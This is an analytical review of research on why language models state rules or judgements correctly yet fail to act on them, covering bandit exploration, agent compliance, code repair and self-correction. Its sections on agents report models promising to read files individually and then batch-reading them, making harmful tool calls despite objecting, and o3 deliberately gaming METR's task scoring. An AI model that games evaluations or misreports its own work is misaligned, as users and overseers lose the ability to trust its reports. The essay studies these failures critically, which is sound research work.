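Most newer studies change something other than the number base, so they don't directly update GPT-4's score. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave problems with rules that contradict known facts to two small models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The larger model's accuracy fell from 75% to 41%, and the smaller model's fell from 64% to 36%. The paper says the models recited what they had memorized. Accuracy alone doesn't establish this, but the paper also cites the models' chains of thought as evidence.

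Recent large models still sometimes lose track of a changed premise. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six of them open-ended questions about how things would be if some fact were different. It reports "premise drift" rates of 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 35.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. "Causal gaps", presumably missing steps in working out what follows from the premise, were much more common, at 49.3% and 70.3%.

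### Computing the right choice and making another

A model can also carry out most of a procedure correctly and then not act on the result. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a game in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, which the player doesn't know. Always pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far is risky, because a button the player has hardly tried may be better.

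The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, deals with this by adding a bonus to each button's average reward. In the version the model wrote out,

UCB value = average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how often the player has pressed this particular button. The player presses the button with the highest value.

Suppose that after ten presses, red has been pressed eight times and paid 0.6 on average, blue has been pressed twice and paid 0.5, and green has never been pressed. The values are:

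- red: 0.6 + √(4.61 / 8) = 1.36
- blue: 0.5 + √(4.61 / 2) = 2.02
- green: infinite, because n is zero

The rule picks green. If green did not exist it would pick blue, even though red has paid more on average.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down the UCB algorithm, compute the value of every button and then choose according to those values. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each. The researchers extracted the values from its reasoning and recomputed each one. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, so small errors in the square roots didn't matter.

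By this standard the model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, or 89% according to the paper's appendix, but its actions often didn't match its reasoning. The main results give 58% "greedy" actions and 21% optimal ones when the reasoning was correct, while the introduction gives 64% greedy. The paper is also unclear about whether 58% and 21% are shares of all steps or only of those with correct reasoning, so the share of remaining actions can't be calculated reliably. Either way, greedy actions were nearly three times as common as optimal ones.

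"Greedy" has an unusual meaning here. An action is optimal if it has the highest UCB value of all, and greedy if it has the highest UCB value only among the buttons already tried. In the example above, green is optimal and blue is greedy. Red, which has the best average so far, counts as neither. Once the player has tried every button, the two actions are the same, and the researchers count it as optimal. Every greedy action in the results therefore happened while at least one button was untried. The gap comes mainly from a failure to try new buttons.

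In one reply printed in the paper, Gemma2 stated the rule correctly but did not apply it. It had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It calculated values of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and wrote that the untried buttons had infinite values. It then named green as the button with the highest value. It explained that the untried buttons were highly prioritized, but that green's value was "high enough to warrant another try".

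Inability does not explain this reply well. The arithmetic contained errors, but pressing a new button requires no arithmetic, and the model had already written that the new buttons had infinite values. Neither does disconnection, because the model mentioned the priority of the untried buttons and gave reasons not to act on it. Override fits better, and the default overriding the rule would be to choose buttons that have already paid. Shallow restatement remains possible, because the model wrote beside the infinite values that it would explore those buttons later, as if the rule recommended trying them at some point rather than requiring it now.

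The percentages may also make the failure look more widespread than it is, because the 3,200 presses were not independent decisions. A model that never tries the last button in a game can make the same mistake at almost every step until the game ends.

Another experiment in the paper supports the view that the failure lies in this one step. When Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button once at the start of an ordinary game, Gemma2 27B came close to matching the UCB rule. It could choose well among the buttons once it had seen the reward from each.

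The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller versions of Gemma2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on their own reasoning and the rewards their choices earned. After training, both versions earned rewards closer to those of the best possible play. The share of buttons the 2-billion-parameter version tried rose by 12 percentage points in games with ten buttons. An extra reward for pressing a new button raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%.

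The experiments support the claim that the trained models explored more and played better, but not the claim in the paper's summary that this training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. Schmied and colleagues measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter version, which they did not train. A model could explore more without following its own calculations more closely.

Training on examples gave the best evidence about ability. After the researchers trained the smallest Gemma2 model to imitate games played with the UCB rule, it did about as well as the rule, whether or not the examples included the calculations. Even a very small model could learn to make these choices, so the failures of models without this training don't reflect a basic limit on what language models can do.

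### Slips that grow with the length of the task

Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models state principles correctly but fail to apply them because their execution is unreliable, and because the parts of a model's processing that explain a procedure are separate from those that carry it out. This explanation combines inability with disconnection. If models are unable to execute a procedure reliably, they should make more mistakes as it gets longer, whereas if explanation and execution are disconnected, they should ignore the rule on short tasks as well.

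GPT-4 adds less accurately as the numbers get longer. In base 10, where no other habit interferes, its accuracy fell from 98% with two-digit numbers to 87% with three digits and 83% with four. In base 9 it fell from 39% to 32% and then 15%. If a model has the same probability p of getting each column right, and errors are independent, its probability of getting an n-column sum right is pⁿ. The base-9 scores correspond to values of p of 0.62, 0.69 and 0.62, which is close to a constant error rate per column.

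Accuracy could fall on longer sums because the model knows the procedure but keeps making slips, or because it falls back on base 10 in a fixed share of columns and longer sums give it more chances to do so. Telling these apart requires looking at the wrong answers. If 14 + 57 usually comes out as 71, that would suggest the model is falling back on base 10, while a mix of 71, 62, 73 and 82 would suggest slips.

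Tests with computer programs show that following a changed condition and completing a longer chain of reasoning are different problems. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses easier tasks, in which a model works out what a program would do after a change, and harder ones, in which it must first infer something it was not told from what the program did. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were almost perfect on the easier tasks but scored less than half on the harder ones. Models without long reasoning mostly scored below 10% on the harder tasks when the programs contained loops, though they could exceed 70% on the easier versions. The models could accept a changed condition but struggled to combine it with an extra inference, which points to inability.

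The drawings in Wu and colleagues' study contain both kinds of error. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write code that draws an object, either normally or upside down or rotated. To test whether it understood the instruction, they also asked it to add a straight line at the top of the picture and checked whether the line was in the right place. In some cases where GPT-4 passed this test, it still gave the default answer, drawing a house or a penguin the usual way up. In others it turned the object as instructed, but the cake or unicorn came out simplified or hard to recognize, which is a failure of execution.

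Comparing two kinds of object gives a rough idea of how much each error matters. Some objects have no usual way up, so the graders could not mark them down for orientation. GPT-4's score on these fell from 76% for normal drawings to 58% for upside-down ones, and this 18-point drop reflects worse drawing. Objects with a usual way up had to be both recognizable and correctly turned, and the score on those fell from 93% to 44%. This 49-point drop also includes objects that GPT-4 left the usual way up. The two groups contain different objects, so the difference between the drops is not an exact measure of the default's influence. With a rotation of 90 degrees, the score fell by 6 points for the first group and 72 for the second.

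## Do models act on their own judgements and promises?

A language model working as an agent can call tools, which are functions that open files, run programs or change records. The software logs every call, so researchers can compare what the model wrote with what it did. The log matters most when an instruction specifies a method, because an agent can produce a good report using one the user ruled out.

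### Promising to read the files one by one

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an agent to open each of fifty files individually with its reading tool and not to use scripts or other agents. The agent agrees, then summarizes all the files in a single call.

Shin scores the words and the actions separately. The verbal compliance rate (VCR) is the share of sessions in which the model's text claims to follow the requested method. The actual compliance rate (ACR) is the share in which the tool log shows that it did. The compliance gap is the difference:

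CG = VCR − ACR.

Another score, the instruction compliance rate, gives partial credit within a session, so a model that reads 25 of 50 files individually gets 50%.

In the main experiment, six models from 2024 and 2025 worked on a set of fifty files, with ten sessions for each of four wordings. In all ten sessions with the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the method but didn't follow it. The other five models also never followed it under this wording, and the six together claimed compliance in at least 90% of these sessions.

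The other wordings make this result harder to interpret. The table gives the instruction compliance rate for each, in percent.

| Model | "do NOT batch read" | "deadline tomorrow" | "as a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 30 | 10 |
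| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 |

Shin describes the default wording only as "check these files" and does not print the full prompts. If that was the whole request, the models had no instruction to break, and reading the files in a batch was a sensible way to check them. Claude's promises suggest that the prompt did contain the instruction and that Shin added the four wordings to it. But then the deadline result would be strange, because a deadline is a reason to take the shortcut, and mentioning one moved Claude from reading no files individually to reading all of them.

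The ban on batch reading is a fairer test because it leaves no doubt about what the user wanted. Four of the six models mostly obeyed it. GPT-4o never did, the clearest failure in the table, but Shin does not report how often GPT-4o promised to comply under that wording.

Inability does not explain the zeros under the default wording for at least two of the models. When Shin removed the batch tools, Claude and GPT-4o-mini read every file individually, so they could make fifty separate calls. This is weak evidence of obedience, since they had no other way to read the files. Llama read only 24% of them. Shin suggests that a preference for delegating is partly built into the model, but Llama had nothing to delegate to and may have stopped early. In another experiment, one correction in the middle of a session was enough to produce compliance in all 30 default-wording sessions. A correction could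 have this effect whether a model had ignored the instruction or misread the request.

Compliance varied with the kind of instruction. When instructed to, the models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. Shin argues that human raters reward visible explanations and cannot see the order of the steps, so training teaches models to explain their decisions but neglect the order of the steps. The masking task supports this argument better than the file task does, because it offered no batch tool for the models to use as a shortcut. The 97% figure is weaker evidence, because chat models tend to explain their decisions even without being asked.

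Agents also seem to follow instructions about method less reliably in ordinary software work. Developers give coding agents standing instructions in context files. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared such instructions with the changes the agents saved to the code. The agents followed conventions about the code itself best, and guidance on testing and process less well. The evidence for any one instruction is limited, because the median instruction applied to only three saved changes. The saved changes also don't show whether the agent had restated a rule before breaking it.

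### Does training on text alone have to produce the gap?

Shin offers a theorem according to which the gap is inevitable when developers reward a model only for its text. It makes three assumptions about the text y, the behaviour b that goes with it, the reward R and the benefit to the user U:

- U depends on b.
- R depends only on y.
- b can vary when y stays the same.

The theorem concludes that the average of VCR − ACR is greater than zero.

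Most of the proof is sound. Suppose two models write "I will read each file individually", and only one does it. A reward that depends on the text alone is the same for both, so training does not favor the honest one. This shows that such training can produce a model that breaks its promises, but it doesn't prove the theorem, which is that such training must produce one.

The last step of the proof goes from showing that a gap can arise to claiming that it must, by adding that behaviour drifts towards whatever takes the least effort. That is not one of the three assumptions, and a reward that ignores behaviour does not penalise effort. A counterexample is a model that always promises to read the files individually and always does, but in a different order each time, for a user who slightly prefers one order. This model satisfies all three assumptions and can earn the highest possible reward,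 yet its gap is zero.

Shin could reply that the third assumption requires compliance itself to vary, so that after making the same promise the model sometimes keeps it and sometimes doesn't. For a model that always promises, this implies a gap, but only because the assumption already includes one. Claude's sessions under the default wording would not satisfy even this version of the assumption, because Claude never complied in them.

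Text-only rewards can also favour careful work. Shin planted errors in the files, so a model that reads each file properly should find more errors and write a report that raters prefer. The experiments also don't support the idea that the failure is inevitable, because Claude read every file individually when the prompt banned batch reading, with no change to its training.

The theorem does identify a real weakness in judging agents by what they write. Nine people read the text of 29 sessions without the tool logs, and by majority verdict they recognized none of the 15 in which the model had complied. Guessing among the three available categories would have got about five of those right, so the text did not help them. They seem to have been too suspicious rather than too trusting.

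### Following a diagnosis that the model judges to be wrong

In Shin's experiments, the models failed by disobeying the user. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model recognizes that an instruction is mistaken and follows it anyway.

Five code models each tried to repair 538 faulty Python programs, which came with tests that show whether a repair works. Each model tried every program three times, once with a correct diagnosis of the bug, once with a wrong one and once with none. The wrong diagnoses sounded like a confident senior developer and told the model what to change. In one program, a call to a function failed because of a misspelled name, but the wrong diagnosis blamed a different function, which handled right turns. The model rewrote the code for turning and left the misspelling alone.

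The researchers then showed each model the same program and wrong diagnosis in a separate query and asked whether the diagnosis had identified the real cause. They report that the models "overwhelmingly" judged it incorrect. Their pass counts correspond to these success rates:

| Model | Repaired with correct diagnosis | Repaired with wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
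| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |

The drop is large and consistent, but it overstates the harm done by obeying a wrong diagnosis. A correct diagnosis helps the model find the bug, so part of the drop comes from losing that help. The runs without any diagnosis are a better baseline. Jaiswal and colleagues report that the wrong diagnosis made the three open models do worse than they did with none, but they do not claim the same for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude. Those two may have failed mostly on bugs that they could not find on their own.

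The knowledge check is also incomplete. The researchers describe asking for verdicts only on wrong diagnoses, so a model that called every diagnosis incorrect would have scored perfectly. Asking about correct diagnoses as well would have shown whether the models could tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

If the verdicts are sound, many failures must have followed a diagnosis that the model could recognize as wrong. Claude failed to repair 215 programs when it had a wrong diagnosis. If it correctly rejected nine out of ten of the 538 wrong diagnoses, it misjudged about 54. Even if all 54 were among the failures, Claude could recognize the diagnosis as wrong in the other 161.

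Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the model's judgement never reaches the process that writes the code. This is the disconnection account, but their results fit the override account equally well. A model might register that the diagnosis looks doubtful and still make the requested change, because training has made following instructions the stronger tendency. Their term "blind obedience" is also too strong, since the models repaired more than half of the programs despite the bad advice. Some of these repairs may even have succeeded because of the advice. In one printed example, the model followed the supposedly wrong diagnosis by extending a loop, and the program passed all 98 tests.

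They also claim that longer reasoning does not help. However, their reasoning test included no wrong diagnoses, and most models did worse with more reasoning because they used up their 5,000 tokens before producing any code, which counted as a failure. The test therefore does not show whether a model with enough tokens to finish reasoning would reject bad advice.

Despite these weaknesses, the study shows that a knowing-doing gap can arise when a model's habit of following instructions overrides its own verdict, rather than from disobedience. Training a model to follow instructions more strictly might help Shin's auditor, but it could make a code model more likely to act on a diagnosis it would reject if asked.

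### Objecting to a request while carrying it out

The verdicts in the code study came from a separate query, but an agent can also object in the same session in which it acts. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 108 plainly unethical workplace requests, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. It varied the language, the social pressure on the model and the developer's standing instructions, for a total of 194,400 trials.

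In 16,822 trials, a model made a tool call with enough content to change something. In 8.57% of those trials, or about 1,440, the model refused or raised an ethical objection but made the harmful call anyway. Each trial counts equally, so the figure mostly reflects the models that made the most calls.

The exact rate is uncertain because another model, o4-mini, labelled the replies. One of the researchers checked 83 Portuguese cases and agreed with only two thirds of the labels for this kind of mismatch. If that held throughout, the confirmed share would be nearer 6%, plus any cases o4-mini missed. Labels from two other companies' models also showed the pattern, but the rates differed. Some mismatches are also hard to separate from plain compliance. For example, Llama 3.3 70B set up the men-only filter for a user writing in Chinese, then added that the action might be subject to legal restrictions,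 and this was counted as plain compliance.

The timing of the objection also matters. The judge read the model's final text together with all the tool calls from the session, so some objections may have come after the call. If a model objected before acting, the objection was in its context when it made the call, but if it acted first, it may have formed the objection only while describing what it had done.

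Most of these models could act on ethical considerations when the developer stressed them. The overall rate of harmful actions was 13.64% without standing instructions to evaluate requests carefully and refuse harmful ones, and 2.76% with them. This suggests that ethical judgement and action are not completely separate, although the models may again have been obeying instructions, this time from the developer instead of the user.

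### Disavowing a shortcut afterwards

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found that some models gamed the scoring of its tasks instead of solving them (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, June 2025). After OpenAI's reasoning model o3 produced a plan to do this, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

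On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted, so the question did not simply prompt it to confess. This makes the question a better check than one to which "yes" is never the right answer. Misunderstanding what the user wanted could also explain the gaming on those other tasks.

METR asked only after o3 had produced the plan, so the answer does not establish what the model considered when it chose to cheat. The same doubt applies to an agent that deletes a user's inbox against instructions and later admits it. METR does have some evidence from the time of the decision, in chains of thought that OpenAI shared from earlier runs. Those that METR's classifier had flagged contained open reasoning about gaming the score. The model took the shortcuts in those runs deliberately, but it can plan to game a score without stating that the user would object.

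Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference in the task where METR tried it. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still planned to game the score in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%, so METR could easily have missed a moderate effect of the wording.

METR concludes that the models understand what users want but seem to have different aims. It points to reinforcement learning, which rewards cheating whenever cheating raises the score. People paid to do METR's tasks almost never gamed the scoring this way, which suggests that the instructions were clear, although these people also had simpler ways to cheat. METR also considers less worrying explanations. A model might treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are fair, and in one task METR could not tell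 whether models had forgotten a rule or were breaking it strategically.

Misaligned aims would be a form of override in which a goal, rather than a familiar answer, outweighs the instruction. A trained habit could produce much the same behaviour. A model that aims for high scores should seek them in many kinds of task, while a habit should appear mainly in situations that resemble its training. METR found gaming more than 43 times as common in one collection of tasks as in another, and in the first collection the model could see the whole scoring function. But this difference fits both explanations, because seeing the function makes cheating easier for a model with an aim and also acts as a cue for a habit.

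Seeking high scores cannot explain why a code model follows a bad diagnosis, since the resulting program fails its tests. A broader possible explanation is that all these models do whatever their training rewarded, whether that was agreeing, obeying or scoring well. This predicts little unless researchers know what a particular model's training rewarded, because it fits an agent that breaks an instruction as well as an agent that obeys a bad instruction.

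## Why do models that find errors in their own output fail to fix them?

When METR asked o3 about its plan to game a score, o3 had to judge text it had already written. A model faces a smaller version of this task whenever it makes a mistake partway through a reply. Suppose it has just written that 1 + 1 = 3. It can then fail in two ways, which have different causes. It may end the reply there with no sign of having noticed the error, although it would have marked the same sum wrong in a user's message. Or it may notice the error but fail to fix it, writing that the answer is wrong and then repeating 3 or giving 4.

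### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Early self-correction methods had a model criticise its own answer and then revise it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that this often failed when the model had no outside information about whether its answer was right. The model might miss the mistake, or it might find the mistake but not know the right step.

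Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding errors and correcting them separately, and stated the result in their title, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. This would explain why unaided self-correction failed. A model that cannot find its mistake gains little from being asked to check its work, even if it could fix the mistake once someone pointed it out. The result does not show whether models miss mistakes equally in any text or mainly in their own.

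### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models respond to the same error in the user's text and in their own. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer into the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The two versions differ only in the position of the marker that separates the user's text from the model's.

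Tsui then compares how often the model reaches the right final answer:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's text) / P(correct | error in the user's text).

A blind spot of 0 means the location of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own text. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

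The main test covered 14 open models without long reasoning and three sets of questions. The easiest set has 286 questions with wrong answers, such as "What letter comes after A?" answered "C". For the middle set, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into the solutions of 1,313 school word problems. The hardest set has 448 mathematics solutions containing mistakes that language models made on their own. The table shows the average share of correct final answers.

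| Questions | Error in the model's text | The same, with "Wait" added | Error in the user's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School word problems | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 50% | 62% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, three models recovered from more than 90% of the errors in their own text, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with chain of thought turned off, recovered from fewer than 1%.

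The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the location of the error explains few of the failures. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89% on the harder mathematics, where it solved 2% of the problems after an error in its own text and 18% after an error in the user's. It failed on the other 82% even when the error was in the user's text, so inability may be enough to explain those failures.

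A model that corrects 1 + 1 = 3 in a user's message can do the sum, so inability is not a plausible explanation for leaving such trivial errors in its own output. Whether the model treats the error differently because it identifies itself as the author is less clear. A user's message requires a reply, and a reply to "The answer is 3" more or less has to agree or disagree. After the same sentence in its own reply, the model can stop, as it does in the example Tsui prints. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment's design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

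The score also depends only on the final answer, so a model that admits the mistake and then makes another counts as failing, just like one that never objects. But models wrote words such as "Wait" and "However" more often in response to a user's error than to their own, by 180% on the word problems and 74% on the harder mathematics. That suggests that many of the failures in their own text involved no objection.

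### Why adding "Wait" helps

Tsui next added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's text and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, to about 7%, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

This is strong evidence that the models could have recovered on the mathematics problems, where they had to work out a specific number. The evidence from the trivial questions is weaker. Half of them offer only two options, such as which of 1 and 2 is smaller, so a model that switches its answer after "Wait" will always be right on those. Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so "Wait" is a reliable hint, and the 89.3% figure does not measure how often the same word would make a model abandon a correct answer. All three words also force the model to keep writing where it might have stopped, so some of their effect may not depend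 on their meaning.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In five collections of ordinary instruction-training data, the typical example contains no "Wait", "But", "However" or similar word. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. These counts exaggerate the difference, because reasoning examples are much longer and "but" often introduces no correction. But people who write or rate model replies prefer polished ones, and a model trained on those gets few examples of an answer being retracted halfway through.

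An experiment supports this explanation better than the counts do. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, over 98% of them from outside mathematics, and its blind spot fell by 76%. On the word problems, its accuracy after an error in its own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy after a user's error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which explains some, but not most, of the narrowing in the gap. Since the examples taught the model little mathematics, they probably taught it to recheck its own text.

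Tsui also looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by computing the average difference in internal activity between the two placements of the error. Subtracting this difference while Llama processed an error in its own text raised its accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. The model's internal representation of whose turn it is therefore affects whether it corrects itself. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting the error, as if it were answering its earlier text. This fits the idea that needing to reply matters at least as much as who wrote the error.

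Adding "Wait" hardly moved the internal activity in this direction, so it must work in some other way. It could strengthen a signal of a possible error that was already present but outweighed by the model's tendency to finish the answer, which would be override. Or it could make the model re-process a sentence it had not evaluated, which would be closer to disconnection. Accuracy before and after the word doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

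### Errors the model really made

The main test used errors that the models had not made themselves, even when the errors appeared in their replies. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected. Accuracy on these errors in the model's own text is zero by construction, because any error the model had corrected would not be in the collection. The formula then gives a blind spot of 100% to any model that corrects even one of them when it appears outside its own text, so the score is uninformative.

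Researchers can still measure how many of these errors a model fixes when they appear in a user's message. The shares ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%, both from Llama-3.1-8B, which fixed about 6 of 138 mathematical errors and 14 of 130 factual ones. Tsui treats these shares as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. They may be slightly too high for a lower bound, because a model that answers the question again can get it right without having found the mistake.

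The other nine tenths are hard to interpret because the models may have been unable to solve those problems, or may have had the knowledge and failed to use it even in a fresh reply. Some of the problems were olympiad-level, and excluding the two hardest sources in one collection raised the shares to between 10% and 13%. Either way, the 64.5% average is not an estimate of how many real errors a model could fix by looking again, and Tsui warns against reading it that way.

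### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a theory that would make training data only part of the story. They describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state h passes from one step to the next, and multiply the effects of all the steps into a single operator F. Its spectral radius ρ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, disturbances die out if ρ is below 1 and persist or grow otherwise. They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when its relative effect on the internal state, κ, satisfies

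κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The two claims do not work together. When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with an effect would meet the threshold, which Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call vacuous in that case. They instead test "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where, under their theory, the blind spot that "Wait" is supposed to fix cannot occur. Their derivation also gives the opposite inequality, κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which they then reverse in words.

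The proof that links ρ to the blind spot has a more basic problem, because it treats an error in the user's message as fixed text and an error in the model's reply as a disturbance of the internal state. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed text that the researcher inserted. The reported measurements are also inconsistent. The average blind spot across four models is given as 64.5%, but the individual figures are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. Neither the proof nor the measurements give a good reason to replace the explanation based on training.

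### Replacing a word while the model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) altered the output of 19 open models repeatedly, whereas Tsui inserted only one error. Whenever a model wrote "the" while answering a simple factual question, software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model was tested on 100 questions with each of 101 substitutes, for a total of 10,100 trials per model.

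Cetoli used surprisal to measure whether the swap disturbed the model's predictions. A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an undisturbed answer. A rise of 0.54 corresponds to a token's probability falling from, say, 0.60 to 0.35.

The models mentioned the odd word in their replies much less consistently. Three of the 19 models also judged by majority vote whether each reply mentioned it, and the share that did ranged from 1% for Phi-4 and one of the Gemma 4 models to 46% for Qwen2.5-14B. The size of the disturbance did not predict how often a model mentioned the word. The predictions of gpt-oss-20B changed most, yet it mentioned the word in only 13% of replies. The models stated that one word had changed into another in fewer than 0.1% of all replies.

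Cetoli concludes that every model registers the tampering internally but that almost none can report it. Higher surprisal is weak evidence for the first claim, because any stray word makes the next words harder to predict, whether or not the model has any information about where the word came from. The comparison may also overstate the rise in surprisal, because the noun after "the" is often less predictable than the average word in an answer. Cetoli notes that comparing the same eight positions with and without the swap would be more thorough, but used the whole undisturbed answer as the baseline because that was faster.

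The swapped word plainly affected what the models wrote, so this is not a clear case of disconnection either. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word. The replies did not identify the cause, which the context does not record. One Qwen model apologized for writing "Rowboat", and another decided that "doormat" was the user's typo. Both explanations were false, but a stray word is more likely to come from a mistake or a typo than from secret interference.

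Some models did correct the errors. When the software replaced "the" with "canoe" as Gemma 4 31B was naming the capital of Australia, the model wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected it to "Canberra". But a full repair was often impossible because the software also replaced the next "the". A model that tried to restate its sentence correctly would repeat the error, and much of the incoherence may come from these repeated replacements rather than from the model's reaction to them.

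### The missing seahorse

A question about emoji produces a similar failure without any interference. In 2025 users noticed that chatbots asked for the seahorse emoji would say they were printing it, print a different animal, label it wrong and try again. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the systems affected. In one exchange that a user posted, GPT-5 printed a unicorn, a dragon, a shrimp and a horse, labeling each one wrong, then gave a jellyfish as its final answer and labeled that wrong too.

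There is no seahorse emoji, and a formal proposal to add one failed in 2018. Theia Vogel, who drew attention to the loop and analysed it in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, suggests two reasons why models expect one (quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*): many people believe it exists, and so many other sea animals have an emoji that a seahorse is a reasonable guess.

At each position, a model produces an internal vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what should come next. The output layer, the last step of the computation, holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. It scores each token by multiplying that token's vector by the internal vector entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher score gives the token a higher probability. In an account that *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes and credits to Brian Huang, a model about to print a seahorse emoji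 builds an internal vector that roughly combines "seahorse" and "emoji".

With three invented features instead of thousands, the vector might have the values 1 for "sea", 1 for "horse" and 2 for "emoji". The scores would then be as follows.

| Token | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog emoji | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

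A seahorse emoji would have 1 in every column and score 4, but the vocabulary has no such token. Some emoji take several tokens, but no sequence of tokens produces a seahorse either, because the Unicode standard has no code for one. The output layer has to divide its probability among the tokens that exist, so the fish or the horse gets the most. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, likewise summarizes Vogel's finding as the model printing the nearest emoji when there is no exact match.

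The printed horse emoji then becomes part of the context. Because the preceding text announced a seahorse, an objection is a likely continuation. On the next attempt, the model builds much the same vector, and the vocabulary still has no seahorse emoji. If the rejected horse in the context lowers the score of another horse, the model prints a different wrong emoji. Sometimes it repeats one it has already rejected. In one chain of thought that a user posted, a model kept returning to the fish emoji after rejecting it for being a fish.

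Know Your Meme records another explanation, that the model keeps retracting its answer because such retractions are common in its training text. Both explanations could be true. The missing token explains why every attempt fails, and the learned pattern could explain why the model tries again instead of stopping. Futurism links the behaviour to chatbots' tendency to please their users, which could explain why ChatGPT agrees that the emoji exists but not why it rejects each emoji it prints.

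Printing the wrong emoji when asked for a seahorse is a clear case of inability, because no seahorse emoji exists. The model understands the request and rejects its own output, and the error does not require a familiar answer to outweigh the right one. Adding "Wait" does not help either, since the model often writes it unprompted and still cannot produce the emoji.

The belief that a seahorse emoji exists is a separate mistake, which a model can correct because it has the words to write that there isn't one. In one posted exchange, Claude 4 printed a unicorn and an octopus, then said there was no seahorse emoji. When the user asked whether it was sure, it reversed its answer and printed a wave.

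### What reasoning models have changed

Reasoning models write "Wait" on their own. When QwQ-32B continued from an error in its own text on the word problems, its first word was "Wait" 73% of the time. Tsui found that the blind spot of reasoning models was small and sometimes negative. When it was negative, they recovered slightly more often from errors in their own text than from errors in the user's.

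Turning on chain of thought raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy after errors in its own text from 4.5% to 89%. Adding "Wait" with chain of thought off raised it to 79%, so most of the improvement did not require long reasoning. The improvement is not universal, since a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fixed 91% of trivial errors in a user's message but only 46% of those in its own output.

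*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a possible reason why these models object so readily. It identifies a direction in the internal activity of two reasoning models, and strengthening the activity along it made them detect more errors. When this direction was scored against the vocabulary, as the output layer scores any internal vector, "Wait", "Nope" and several Chinese words for "but" ranked near the top. More objections are useful only if the model still accepts correct work, since a model that rejected everything would catch every error.

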